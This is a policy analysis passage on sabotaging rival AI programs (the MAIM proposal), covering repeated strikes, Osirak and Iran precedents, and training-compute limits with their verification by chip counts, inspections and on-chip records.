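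Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a training data center underground could take three to five times as long and raise total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even so, the UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant facilities for a major AI project, as well as spreading it over more sites.

The target may not want to separate its AI training from civilian computing. If both run in the same building, a striker that cares about civilians has more reason to hold back, because an attack could also disrupt banks and hospitals. A striker could hit a separate training site in the desert with less harm to civilians. Such a site may also look like the secretive superintelligence project that Hendrycks and colleagues warn would provoke an attack. The target would have good reason to separate its training only if it expected something in return, such as a promise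 not to attack the civilian sites.

That promise would work only if the striker could check what each site did. Satellites can show a site's size and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by an AI that examines the code on-site and reports only whether the site is building a dangerous new model. They call this speculative. Findings from human inspectors would soon be out of date, since the company could change the software after they left.

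Another option is to lock the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that need explicit authorization to switch between training and running models, or to connect to more chips than their license allows. This would make cheating much harder if the target couldn't tamper with the chips, but someone has to control the authorization. The striker would have little reason to trust locks that the target controlled. If the striker controlled them, it would have power over part of the target's economy, which the target would be reluctant to give any rival, let alone one that had just attacked it. They could share control so that neither could unlock a chip alone, but the striker could then block a change that the target urgently needed.

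Even perfect locks might not stop the work the striker feared most, because a site that only ran finished models could still run thousands of AI agents doing AI research. To rule this out, inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on as well as which mode the chips were in. A company would find that much harder to allow, because the agents' work might include its customers' secrets and its own best ideas.

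## Rebuilding and repeated strikes

A target that loses a data center will probably build another. The striker then has to accept that the delay is over or attack again, and each further attack makes it harder for the target to believe that the striker only wants to slow it down. The striker may also misread the target, which will try to protect its new sites and may therefore seem to be hiding something.

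### What a strike leaves behind

Bombs destroy buildings and chips, but a developer that keeps copies of its trained model in several cities loses nothing the model has learned. The model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. The developer's code and most of its staff will probably survive too. Once the developer has chips again, it can resume where it stopped.

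How long rebuilding takes depends on what has to be replaced. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built its first Colossus data center in 122 days in 2024, inside a former appliance factory in Memphis. Building from bare ground is slower, taking roughly one to four years for campuses that draw a gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's 2025 figures. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that a chip takes up to six months to make and package, but customers also have to wait for supply to become available. In October 2025 SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory in AI chips, said it had already sold its entire output for 2026. If the chip factories were lost as well, replacing them would take years. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024.

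New chips also shrink the delay over time. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year, a strike destroys 90% of it, and new chips keep arriving on the original schedule. The country gets back to its old total in 11 months. Without the strike, it would have reached four times that total in two years, and with the strike it gets there only three and a half months later. This assumes that someone keeps paying for data centers that a rival might bomb. Private investors may refuse, and then the government would have to pay.

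The government might also decide who gets the surviving chips. Suppose the leading developer has 20% of the country's AI chips, and a strike destroys half of everyone's. If the government gives the leader 90% of what remains, the leader ends up with 45% of the original total, more than twice what it had before. If those chips are suitable for training, the strike will have sped up the project it was meant to slow.

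### Each strike may buy less

Suppose the first strike delays the target by 12 months. The target then spreads its chips over more sites, and each later strike adds half as much delay as the one before. The total delay is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on, which stays below 24 months however many strikes follow. In general, if the first strike causes a delay of g months and each later one adds a fraction r of the delay before it, the limit is g / (1 − r). For a first delay of 12 months, the limit is 60 months if r is 80% and 16 months if r is 25%.

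In the pricing model, the striker loses 25 by striking, and a year's delay is worth 120 divided by the number of years until AGI. The last column of the table shows how near AGI must be for each strike to be worthwhile.

| Strike | Months gained | Total months gained | Worthwhile if AGI is within |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 4.8 years |
| Second | 6 | 18 | 2.4 years |
| Third | 3 | 21 | 1.2 years |
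| Fourth | 1.5 | 22.5 | 7 months |

A striker that thought AGI was three years away would strike once and stop, because another six months of delay would be worth only 20. But if it still feared the target's program when AGI was seven months away, it would risk war to gain about six weeks of delay. Diminishing returns therefore don't guarantee that the strikes will end.

Later strikes could also cause more delay than the first. In the earlier example of ten sites, training didn't slow until the target lost the fifth. Early strikes use up a target's slack, such as idle chips and customers it can let down. They may also frighten off investors or teach the striker how to find sites. If each strike caused at least as much delay as the one before, the total delay would have no limit. Nobody has measured r for an AI program, and the striker would have to guess it before the first attack.

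### A second strike is harder to forgive

In the two-striker model, the target starts with a 20% suspicion that its rival seeks dominance, and a dominance-seeker is three times as likely to strike as a delay-seeker. Each strike therefore triples the odds that the rival seeks dominance, raising the target's suspicion to 43% after the first strike, 69% after the second and 87% after the third.

The second strike matters most for retaliation. In five of the variations tried earlier, the target held back after one strike, but a second strike makes retaliation the better choice in all five.

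This calculation treats each strike as independent evidence, which it probably isn't. A delay-seeker that has struck once has shown that it will accept the risk, and it has the same reason to strike again when the target rebuilds. Suppose that after a first strike, a dominance-seeker would strike again 90% of the time and a delay-seeker 75%. Suspicion would then rise from 43% to only 47% after the second strike and 52% after the third. A target that understood this would react much less strongly to repeated strikes.

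Another strike would be even weaker evidence of a bid for dominance if the striker had promised in advance to hit any site that broke a particular rule. Both kinds of striker would then have a reputation to protect. If a dominance-seeker had a 90% chance of enforcing the rule and a delay-seeker had an 85% chance, another strike would raise suspicion from 43% to 44%. But the rule has to be narrow, because a dominance-seeker would willingly announce that it would bomb any data center its rival built.

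Restraint is also evidence of the striker's motive. In the original model, a dominance-seeker holds back 40% of the time and a delay-seeker 80%. If the striker passes up one clear opportunity to strike again, the target's estimate that it seeks dominance falls from 43% to 27%, below the 30% at which the target retaliates. The target would learn much less from restraint if it had built nothing worth hitting.

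### Hardening looks like preparation for a dash

A state that has been attacked has an obvious defensive reason to harden and disperse its data centers. A state planning a secret dash to superintelligence would also take these steps. Other states might find them more suspicious if there had been no attack.

Suppose the striker initially sees a 30% chance that its rival is planning a dash. Suppose also that in peacetime, 60% of states planning a dash would harden their sites, compared with 10% of other states. Seeing the rival harden its sites in peacetime would then raise the striker's suspicion to 72%. After a strike, nearly every state would harden its sites, say 95% of those planning a dash and 80% of the others, so the same observation should raise suspicion only to 34%. A striker that forgot its own strike had caused the hardening would be more than twice as suspicious as it should be.

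Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this mistake. They write that if, despite milder attacks, a rival hardens its program and dismisses demands for transparency and talks, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and can consider stronger measures. The refusal to talk makes that inference more reasonable, but a government that has just lost a data center may turn inspectors away because it thinks they would choose the next target.

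*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that rivals have less to gain from a conflict and American progress continues. This is almost the opposite of what MAIM's defenders want. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it.

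They draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War, such as missile submarines. Since neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a surprise attack, neither had much to gain by attacking first. The comparison works less well for AI, because a hidden submarine only preserves its owner's ability to retaliate, while a protected AI program keeps making its owner stronger. If leads fade over time, resilience seems clearly better than vulnerability because it removes the temptation to strike. But if leads compound, resilience takes away a rival's last means of stopping the leader, so the rival has a reason to attack before the work is finished. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, which would help if either side believed the assurances.

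Protection against spies could cause a similar problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centers that would run finished models and protect them from theft by advanced states. A rival that could no longer see inside might assume the worst. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should stop short of the highest level of security, so that rivals can follow what is happening and rely on cyberattacks instead of bombs. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal, and any government would find it hard to justify at home.

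States could instead agree to limit hardening before anyone has done much of it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, raise the possibility of an international ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines, and cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the superpowers limited missile defenses that might have undermined nuclear deterrence. A government would accept a ban on hardening much more readily before any of its data centers had been bombed.

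### Can sabotage keep working?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that sabotage would stop a rival's AI program. Cyberattacks alone may not be enough, and a target can rebuild its data centers, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. They add that doubts about success weaken the threat of sabotage, because a state has less reason to risk a war over an attack that may fail. They sketch an alternative in which the United States hardens its program, promises massive retaliation and makes its progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

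David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to dangerous AI development. He argues that sabotaging a training run at best sets the developer back somewhat, and notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he watched, players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but sabotage never halted AI development, even when it included kinetic strikes. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

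He concludes that if a delay is too small a penalty to deter a state that thinks its survival is at stake, the striker will have to threaten assets unrelated to AI. It could then hardly claim that it wanted only to slow AI progress.

Barnett and Scher ask whether defenders will eventually close off every method of sabotage. Each attack uses up a method by showing the target what to fix, so the threat might gradually disappear.

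MAIM's defenders have published two main replies. One, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, is that states should work to keep large AI projects exposed, for instance by agreeing to concentrate their compute. In the other, Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

The first reply depends on the target's consent, which a state that has just been attacked is unlikely to give. The second is better, but if strikes can delay the target by at most 24 months, the two governments have only that long to agree on inspections, and they would have to negotiate while one is bombing the other.

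### Iraq after Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to operate. Prime Minister Menachem Begin set a very broad rule for future strikes by declaring that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources, including nuclear scientists, for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She finds that before the attack Iraq had been drifting toward a nuclear option but had not firmly decided to build a bomb. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein backed a secret weapons program that enriched uranium instead of relying on a reactor. This route was harder and slower, and the program was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. In her view, the attack gained time but made Iraq a more determined opponent.

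Hal Brands and David Palkki give more weight to what Saddam wanted before Israel's 1981 attack. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), they use captured Iraqi records to argue that in the 1970s and 1980s he saw nuclear weapons as a way to neutralize Israel's arsenal and fight a long conventional war. If so, the attack can't have created his ambition. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli commander for making that war easier.

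The two accounts are partly compatible. Saddam may have wanted a bomb all along and organized a serious effort only after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Nobody can know how soon Iraq would have had a bomb without the strike, so the length of the delay remains a guess.

The evidence on dispersal is clearer. Osirak had been easy to find because it was a declared reactor with French engineers on site. The attack on it pushed Iraq toward a program that its enemies could barely see. American planners entered the Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, according to the Air Force's survey, and inspectors later found more than 20.

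### Iran since June 2025

Iran's nuclear program has survived many more attacks. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, an enrichment site, and Iran said it would build a replacement inside nearby mountains. Days after another explosion there in April 2021, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. It may have wanted leverage in sanctions talks as well as revenge, but the sabotage didn't persuade it to stop.

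Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. His defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the mission was not about regime change, but later that day Trump publicly asked why there shouldn't be one.

Estimates of the damage varied widely. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. A leaked early assessment by American military intelligence put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon soon after said up to two years. The attackers struck again in February 2026, well before two years had passed. Trump again listed preventing an Iranian bomb among his reasons, but this time the opening attack killed Iran's supreme leader. An Iranian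 official who had believed Hegseth in 2025 would have had little reason to believe a similar promise after that.

In August 2026, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reported that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60% to make up to ten bombs if it were processed further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, put the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms. In March, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* estimates that removing and disposing of the material would take weeks, if not months.

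Reports differ on whether Iran is rebuilding. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that there was no evidence of repairs at the sites damaged in 2025 and 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The Jewish Chronicle's *UN watchdog raises ‘serious proliferation concern’ over Iranian nuclear facilities* says Iran had reportedly begun rebuilding after the 2025 strikes. Grossi's statement deserves more weight because it is more specific, but it covers only the damaged sites. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that satellite images showed new construction at a tunnel complex near Natanz.

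If Grossi is right, repeated strikes have worked better in one respect than one would expect from the halving example. Attackers that can fly over a country more or less freely may be able to keep its known sites out of use. But in doing so, they seem to have lost much of what they knew about the rest.

According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted uranium from peaceful uses.

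Lebanon24's *طهران تربط التفتيش النووي بضمانات أمنية* (2026) reports that Iran says inspections can't resume until the security consequences of the attacks have been dealt with. It also reports that Iran's Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, now considers it necessary to study leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran may be hiding a weapons program, or it may fear that inspectors' findings would help the attackers choose their next targets. Both explanations fit its behavior, so the attackers can't safely infer much from it.

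### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Unlike Iraq and Iran, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a striker would have much more to fear from a second attack than Israel did. This is a good reason to doubt that either country would carry out a long series of kinetic strikes on the other, though repeated cyberattacks are easier to imagine.

A developer can also copy its model weights in hours and keep the copies somewhere else. If an attacker buries Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium under a mountain, Iran has no spare copy and has to dig it out. The developer's replacement chips will probably be better than the ones it lost. If the computing a dollar buys grows by 40% a year, a developer that replaces three-year-old chips gets 2.7 times as much computing from the same budget.

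On the other hand, an attacker could find a rebuilt data center more easily than a rebuilt enrichment plant. Iran put centrifuges inside a mountain, but a big data center's heat and power use would be hard to hide there. To avoid detection, the target would have to train advanced models effectively across many small sites, which would be slower with today's methods.

Iran's attackers could also specify what they most wanted to prevent, uranium enriched to about 90%, and inspectors with access could measure the enrichment level. Governments have not agreed on a comparable threshold for AI. Without one, a target that wanted the strikes to stop wouldn't know what it had to give up.

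## A training-compute limit as the declared end of coercion

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest thing AI has to a uranium enrichment level. An attacking state could announce that it will end its strikes once the target stops training models above a published number of operations. The target would then know what it had to give up, and other governments could tell when it had met the demand.

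### Counting the operations

Developers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the multiplications and additions that chips carry out. For today's language models, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's internal numbers, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how each parameter should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

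An inspector who doubted the developer's account of its model could instead estimate training compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. The European Commission (2025) describes both approaches in its guidelines for developers, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives two of its examples. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and its total of 7.5 × 10^22 operations matches the formula. The other used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for a total of 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed.

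The two sides would still have to agree on some definitions. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations if only the parameters in use are counted and 6 × 10^25 if all of them are. The lower estimate is correct because idle parameters need no arithmetic, but a hostile government could cite the higher one unless the terms of the limit ruled it out.

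### Existing thresholds

Several laws and proposals already use training-compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the rule in the EU AI Act, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team propose a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt.

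| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties |
| Draft treaty, new models | 10^24 | Ban |
| Draft treaty, further training of existing models | 10^23 | Ban |
| Draft treaty, any training | 10^22 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |

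The Californian and European rules regulate large models without forbidding them. The 70-billion-parameter model falls below both thresholds, but the treaty would ban it, along with much of what companies already make. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. The treaty would still let people run these models, because developers have released many of them publicly and can't recall them.

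A striker couldn't simply adopt a regulator's compute threshold, because regulators' thresholds will tend to rise as developers train larger models, while a striker that wants to hold capability down needs one that falls. California's law requires officials to recommend updates that keep its definition focused on frontier models, and the European Commission similarly describes its category as covering the most advanced models of the time.

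### The appeal of a number

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers can estimate in advance how many operations the training will take. Numerical caps also leave less room for conflicting interpretations, and the treaty's drafters cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons.

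Publishing a specific limit also restrains the striker, at least a little. A striker that demands an end to "dangerous AI research" can always find more research to call dangerous, but one that demands that training stay below 10^25 operations needs a new excuse to strike again if the target complies. A training limit also looks like the kind of narrow rule, announced in advance, whose enforcement in the two-striker model raised the target's suspicion by only one percentage point, from 43% to 44%.

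### Why the limit would have to fall

A training-compute limit weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Some estimates are higher, including the tenfold rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, a capability that takes L operations today will take L / e^t after t years. The table starts from a capability that takes 10^25 operations.

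| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 10^22 |

A striker that wanted to keep the target below a fixed level of capability would have to lower the limit to match. After three years of sixfold gains, the limit would forbid even the Commission's example model, which has 3.8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop. A restriction that at first affected only a few giant projects would by then cover university departments and start-ups.

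The target would see a rival that demanded one thing, got it, and then demanded more. Suppose the target would lose 45 from a strike, as in the pricing model when the target expects AGI soon, and that refusing the limit brings a strike with a probability of 80%. Refusing then has an expected loss of 36. If complying means losing 18 in AI progress, the target should comply as long as it sees less than a 40% chance that the striker will attack anyway. If a lower limit raises the loss from complying to 27, that chance has to be below 20%, and at 36 complying isn't worthwhile even if the striker is certain to keep its word. Each time the striker lowers the limit, the target loses more by complying and has more reason to doubt the promise that complying will prevent a strike.

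The striker could instead leave the limit unchanged and let efficiency gains make it obsolete. Suppose it fears a system that would take 10^27 operations to train today, and sets the limit at 10^25. The target can't legally build that system until efficiency has improved a hundredfold, which takes 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2.6 at the sixfold rate. This may be enough for a striker that wants only a few years of delay. It could set the limit once and promise never to change it, which would give the target some evidence that it wanted only delay.

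But many people who want a delay want it to last until someone knows how to control superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. A fixed limit can't stay effective that long. Scher and colleagues also note that progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of about 7.2 by itself, roughly two years' progress at the usual rate. After another discovery like that, the striker would have to either accept that its limit had become much weaker or suddenly demand a much lower one.

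The draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because the compute limit could stay where it was if algorithms stopped improving. But this extends the demand from how much compute a country may use for training to what its scientists may study. The treaty would have inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they work, and would place foreign auditors inside some organizations. Larger training runs could use only methods on an approved list. Two governments that both feared superintelligence might agree to this, but a government that had just lost its data centers would probably see it as an attempt to cripple its science.

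### What the formula leaves out

Even an unchanging limit would miss some ways of improving AI. With reinforcement learning, the total depends on what counts as training. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempted solutions and then trains on the best tenth. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10^23, while the training takes only 4.2 × 10^22. Under the treaty's limit of 10^23 for existing models, the work is legal if only the training counts and illegal if the generation counts too. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in its total, but some vagueness about what that covers is more tolerable in a transparency law than in a rule that decides whether to bomb, which has to be exact.

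A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. An answer that takes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses 100 times as much computing as one that takes 500. Scher and colleagues see this as an early sign that training compute may become a worse guide to capability. They recommend acting before anyone trains a model that is dangerous simply to run, because controls on running models would have to be much more intrusive than controls on training.

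In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The formula counts only the small model's training, even if the larger model took 10^26 operations to train. A target could therefore comply with the limit while distilling large models it trained before the strike, or foreign ones. The striker could demand that the larger model's operations count as well, but then almost any model that had learned from a chatbot's answers might exceed the limit.

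The target might also spread its training over many small sites. The draft treaty requires monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the treaty's assumptions, 16 such chips would take two years to reach 10^24 operations. A hundred clusters of 15 chips would take about eight days if they worked together perfectly, or 16 days if slow connections halved their speed. The treaty forbids this by counting chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, and by restricting research on distributed training. The striker would still have to find the clusters, which would be hard because each could fit in a cupboard.

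### What inspectors could check

The main methods of checking a limit can establish quite different things, and some are much further along than others.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | The most training a country could do | What the chips are doing; small hidden clusters | Good for the largest sites, poor for small ones |
| Power, heat and network measurements | Whether a site is busy, with clues to the kind of work | The total operations in a particular run | Useful clues, not enough alone |
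| Inspections | Code, data and records; inspectors can rerun samples of the work | Sites nobody has declared | Routine in nuclear plants, new to AI |
| On-chip records | What each chip has done | Chips without the feature, or with altered records | Secure versions may be years away |

Chip counts are the easiest to get. Scher and colleagues think sites with more than 100,000 H100s, or the equivalent, are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about four months to reach 10^25 operations.

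Counting chips reveals very little about whether a known site is obeying the limit. On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. A company could break the limit over a weekend and use the chips to serve customers for the rest of the year, so inspectors would have to watch continuously or rely on records that the company couldn't alter. Restricting the network between chips would help, because large training runs depend on fast connections.

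On-chip records could make all this less intrusive. In a 2024 estimate for CNAS, Aarne, Fist and Withers said that versions secure against a government cheating in secret were two to five years away. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then and thought the estimate of two to five years still applied, which puts the earliest date in late 2027. Less secure versions might take only months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists methods that need research well before anyone relies on them, and warns that methods able to withstand a highly capable AI working against them may be very difficult to build.

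The draft treaty therefore starts with on-site inspectors. Nuclear inspectors have long experience of this work, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and some 23,000 seals in place around the world. But on-site inspection depends on the host country letting inspectors in.

### What bombing does to inspections

The treaty would have each country register every covered cluster, with its location and the chips' serial numbers. Countries would have to keep the number of sites manageable, and inspectors might need to be able to reach each one from an international airport within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that concentrated chips are also easier to disable. A country at peace might accept this, but a country under attack would see the register as a list of targets, and its safest course would be to scatter its chips and keep their locations secret.

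Bombing also destroys the evidence of how many chips the target has left, because the striker can't count chips under rubble. Suppose a strike hits a site with 20,000 chips, and the target reports that it lost all of them. If 5% survived and the target hid them, it still has 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 operations in four months. The draft treaty counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, which makes sense for chips that wear out but doesn't help after an air raid. Inspectors in Iran have a similar problem with uranium they can no longer account for.

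A striker that wanted a verifiable limit would therefore be much better off negotiating inspections before attacking. If it attacks first, it may have to accept weaker evidence for some time, such as satellite images and purchase records, and treat the lack of full access as an ordinary consequence of the attack. It would also have to keep inspectors' findings from the officers who choose targets, and convince the side it attacked that it had done so.

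### The missing trigger

A limit partly answers a long-standing objection to MAIM, that nobody knows what would justify an attack. Mazarr, at RAND, saw no obvious threshold and doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would be good enough to act on. MIRI adds that a rival could advance in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. According to MIRI, Hendrycks gave thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line, and expected this to take months and be visible from outside. MIRI replies that the process might go faster, and that a state that waited for that red line would have almost no margin for error.

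MIRI also finds a circularity in the proposal. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a state may be unable to tell whether its rival has crossed the line that would justify the sabotage.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that compute would be a good trigger. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. It might also overlook a new algorithm that mattered far more than the chips. The article cites DeepSeek-R1, which startled American officials and investors in January 2025 although it needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A limit of 10^25 would have allowed R1, while the treaty's limit of 10^24 would have caught it along with dozens of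 models that alarmed nobody.

The AI Frontiers article raises three further problems: progress may come too fast for spies to follow, development may spread over too many laboratories, and spying to monitor a rival's progress can turn into stealing its secrets. It also expresses doubt that the AI inspectors suggested in the MAIM proposal will arrive in time. It recommends instead that states track more things, including algorithms, data, talent and energy, and set clear thresholds for action. These two recommendations are in tension. A dozen indicators may describe a rival's progress better than one, but the target can't comply with them if the striker weighs them in private.

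As a remedy, MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. This largely deals with the circularity, because satellites and trade records can reveal a big new site without the owner's consent. It also leaves more time to talk. But an earlier line forbids more ordinary business. A striker that bombed a chip factory to prevent a training run several years away would find it very hard to explain why this wasn't an attack on a competitor's economy.

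A training-compute limit gives the target a clear rule. This addresses the objection that strikes lack a defined trigger better than the objection that violations are hard to observe. The striker would still often have to decide, on poor evidence, whether the target had broken the limit.

### Iran's enrichment cap

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tested a similar arrangement. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it, in exchange for sanctions relief. IAEA inspectors could measure both, and they repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits.

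The United States withdrew in May 2018 anyway. President Trump objected that key limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Two weeks later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in July 2019.

The pattern recurred less clearly in 2025. In April the American envoy Steve Witkoff said that Iran didn't need to enrich beyond 3.67%, and a day later that it had to eliminate its enrichment program. In May he ruled out even 1% of an enrichment capability. Iran was by then enriching to 60%, so Washington had a better reason to distrust it than in 2018. Israel attacked in June, two days before the next scheduled round of talks.

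The 2018 demand is the more troubling precedent, because Iran was complying at the time. Technical progress could not explain the demand either, since uranium enriched to 3.67% was no closer to a bomb in 2018 than in 2015. A new American government demanded zero enrichment because it wanted more than the old one. With AI, a striker would have a technical reason to lower the limit as well as the usual political ones, and the target would struggle to tell which reason was behind the change.

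American officials estimated that the nuclear deal with Iran lengthened the time the country would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. A numerical limit and inspections can work while both sides want them to, but they did much less to hold the United States, the stronger side, to the deal after it changed its mind.

### Terms that would make a limit credible

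The target could tolerate a falling limit more easily if both sides had agreed in advance how far it would fall. Suppose the limit starts at 10^25 operations and drops each January by the measured gain in efficiency, but never by more than a factor of three in a year and never below 10^24. The target then knows the limit will be no lower than 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 10^24 from the third year on. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the striker has to tolerate legal runs that, after three years, match what takes 2.2 × 10^26 operations today.

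An agreed formula for lowering the limit also changes what the target can infer from a cut. If 90% of dominance-seekers and 50% of delay-seekers would lower the limit without warning, an unannounced cut raises the target's estimate of the probability that the striker seeks dominance from 43% to 57%. If nearly all strikers of both kinds would follow the formula, a cut that follows it barely changes that estimate.

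The European Union's rules, California's rules and the draft treaty all allow compute thresholds to be revised, but none gives a formula that a developer could use to work out the threshold for 2029. The European Commission can amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, and California's officials must make yearly recommendations, the first by 1 January 2027. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it.

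Someone would have to measure the efficiency gain and decide whether a particular run broke the rule. The Executive Council would make a poor neutral judge. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. The treaty has the council review any attack that a member makes in its name, but if the United States struck China, a finding against the strike would seem to need American agreement. Giving both countries a veto is probably realistic, since neither would join without one. A panel with one expert from each side and a third chosen by those two might be acceptable if it ruled only on facts, such as whether a run exceeded 10^25 operations. The IAEA had roughly this role in Iran, and its findings didn't keep the United States in the deal, though they did make it harder for Washington to blame Iran for the collapse.

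An end date would be the clearest evidence that the striker wants only a delay. The draft treaty instead lasts indefinitely, with a review every three years, and a country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. These terms suit a treaty meant to hold until superintelligence is safe, but a target would find them hard to distinguish from permanent inferiority. A three-year limit, renewable only by mutual consent, would be easier to accept. The striker would worry that the target would race ahead once the limit expired. If efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^25 operations could by then do what takes 2.7 × 10^26 today, and the target could train as large a model as its chips allowed. Raising the limit in steps over the final year or two would reduce that risk. An end date would also be politically difficult. The Iran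 deal's expiry dates made it bearable for Iran but became one of the main arguments of its critics in Washington.

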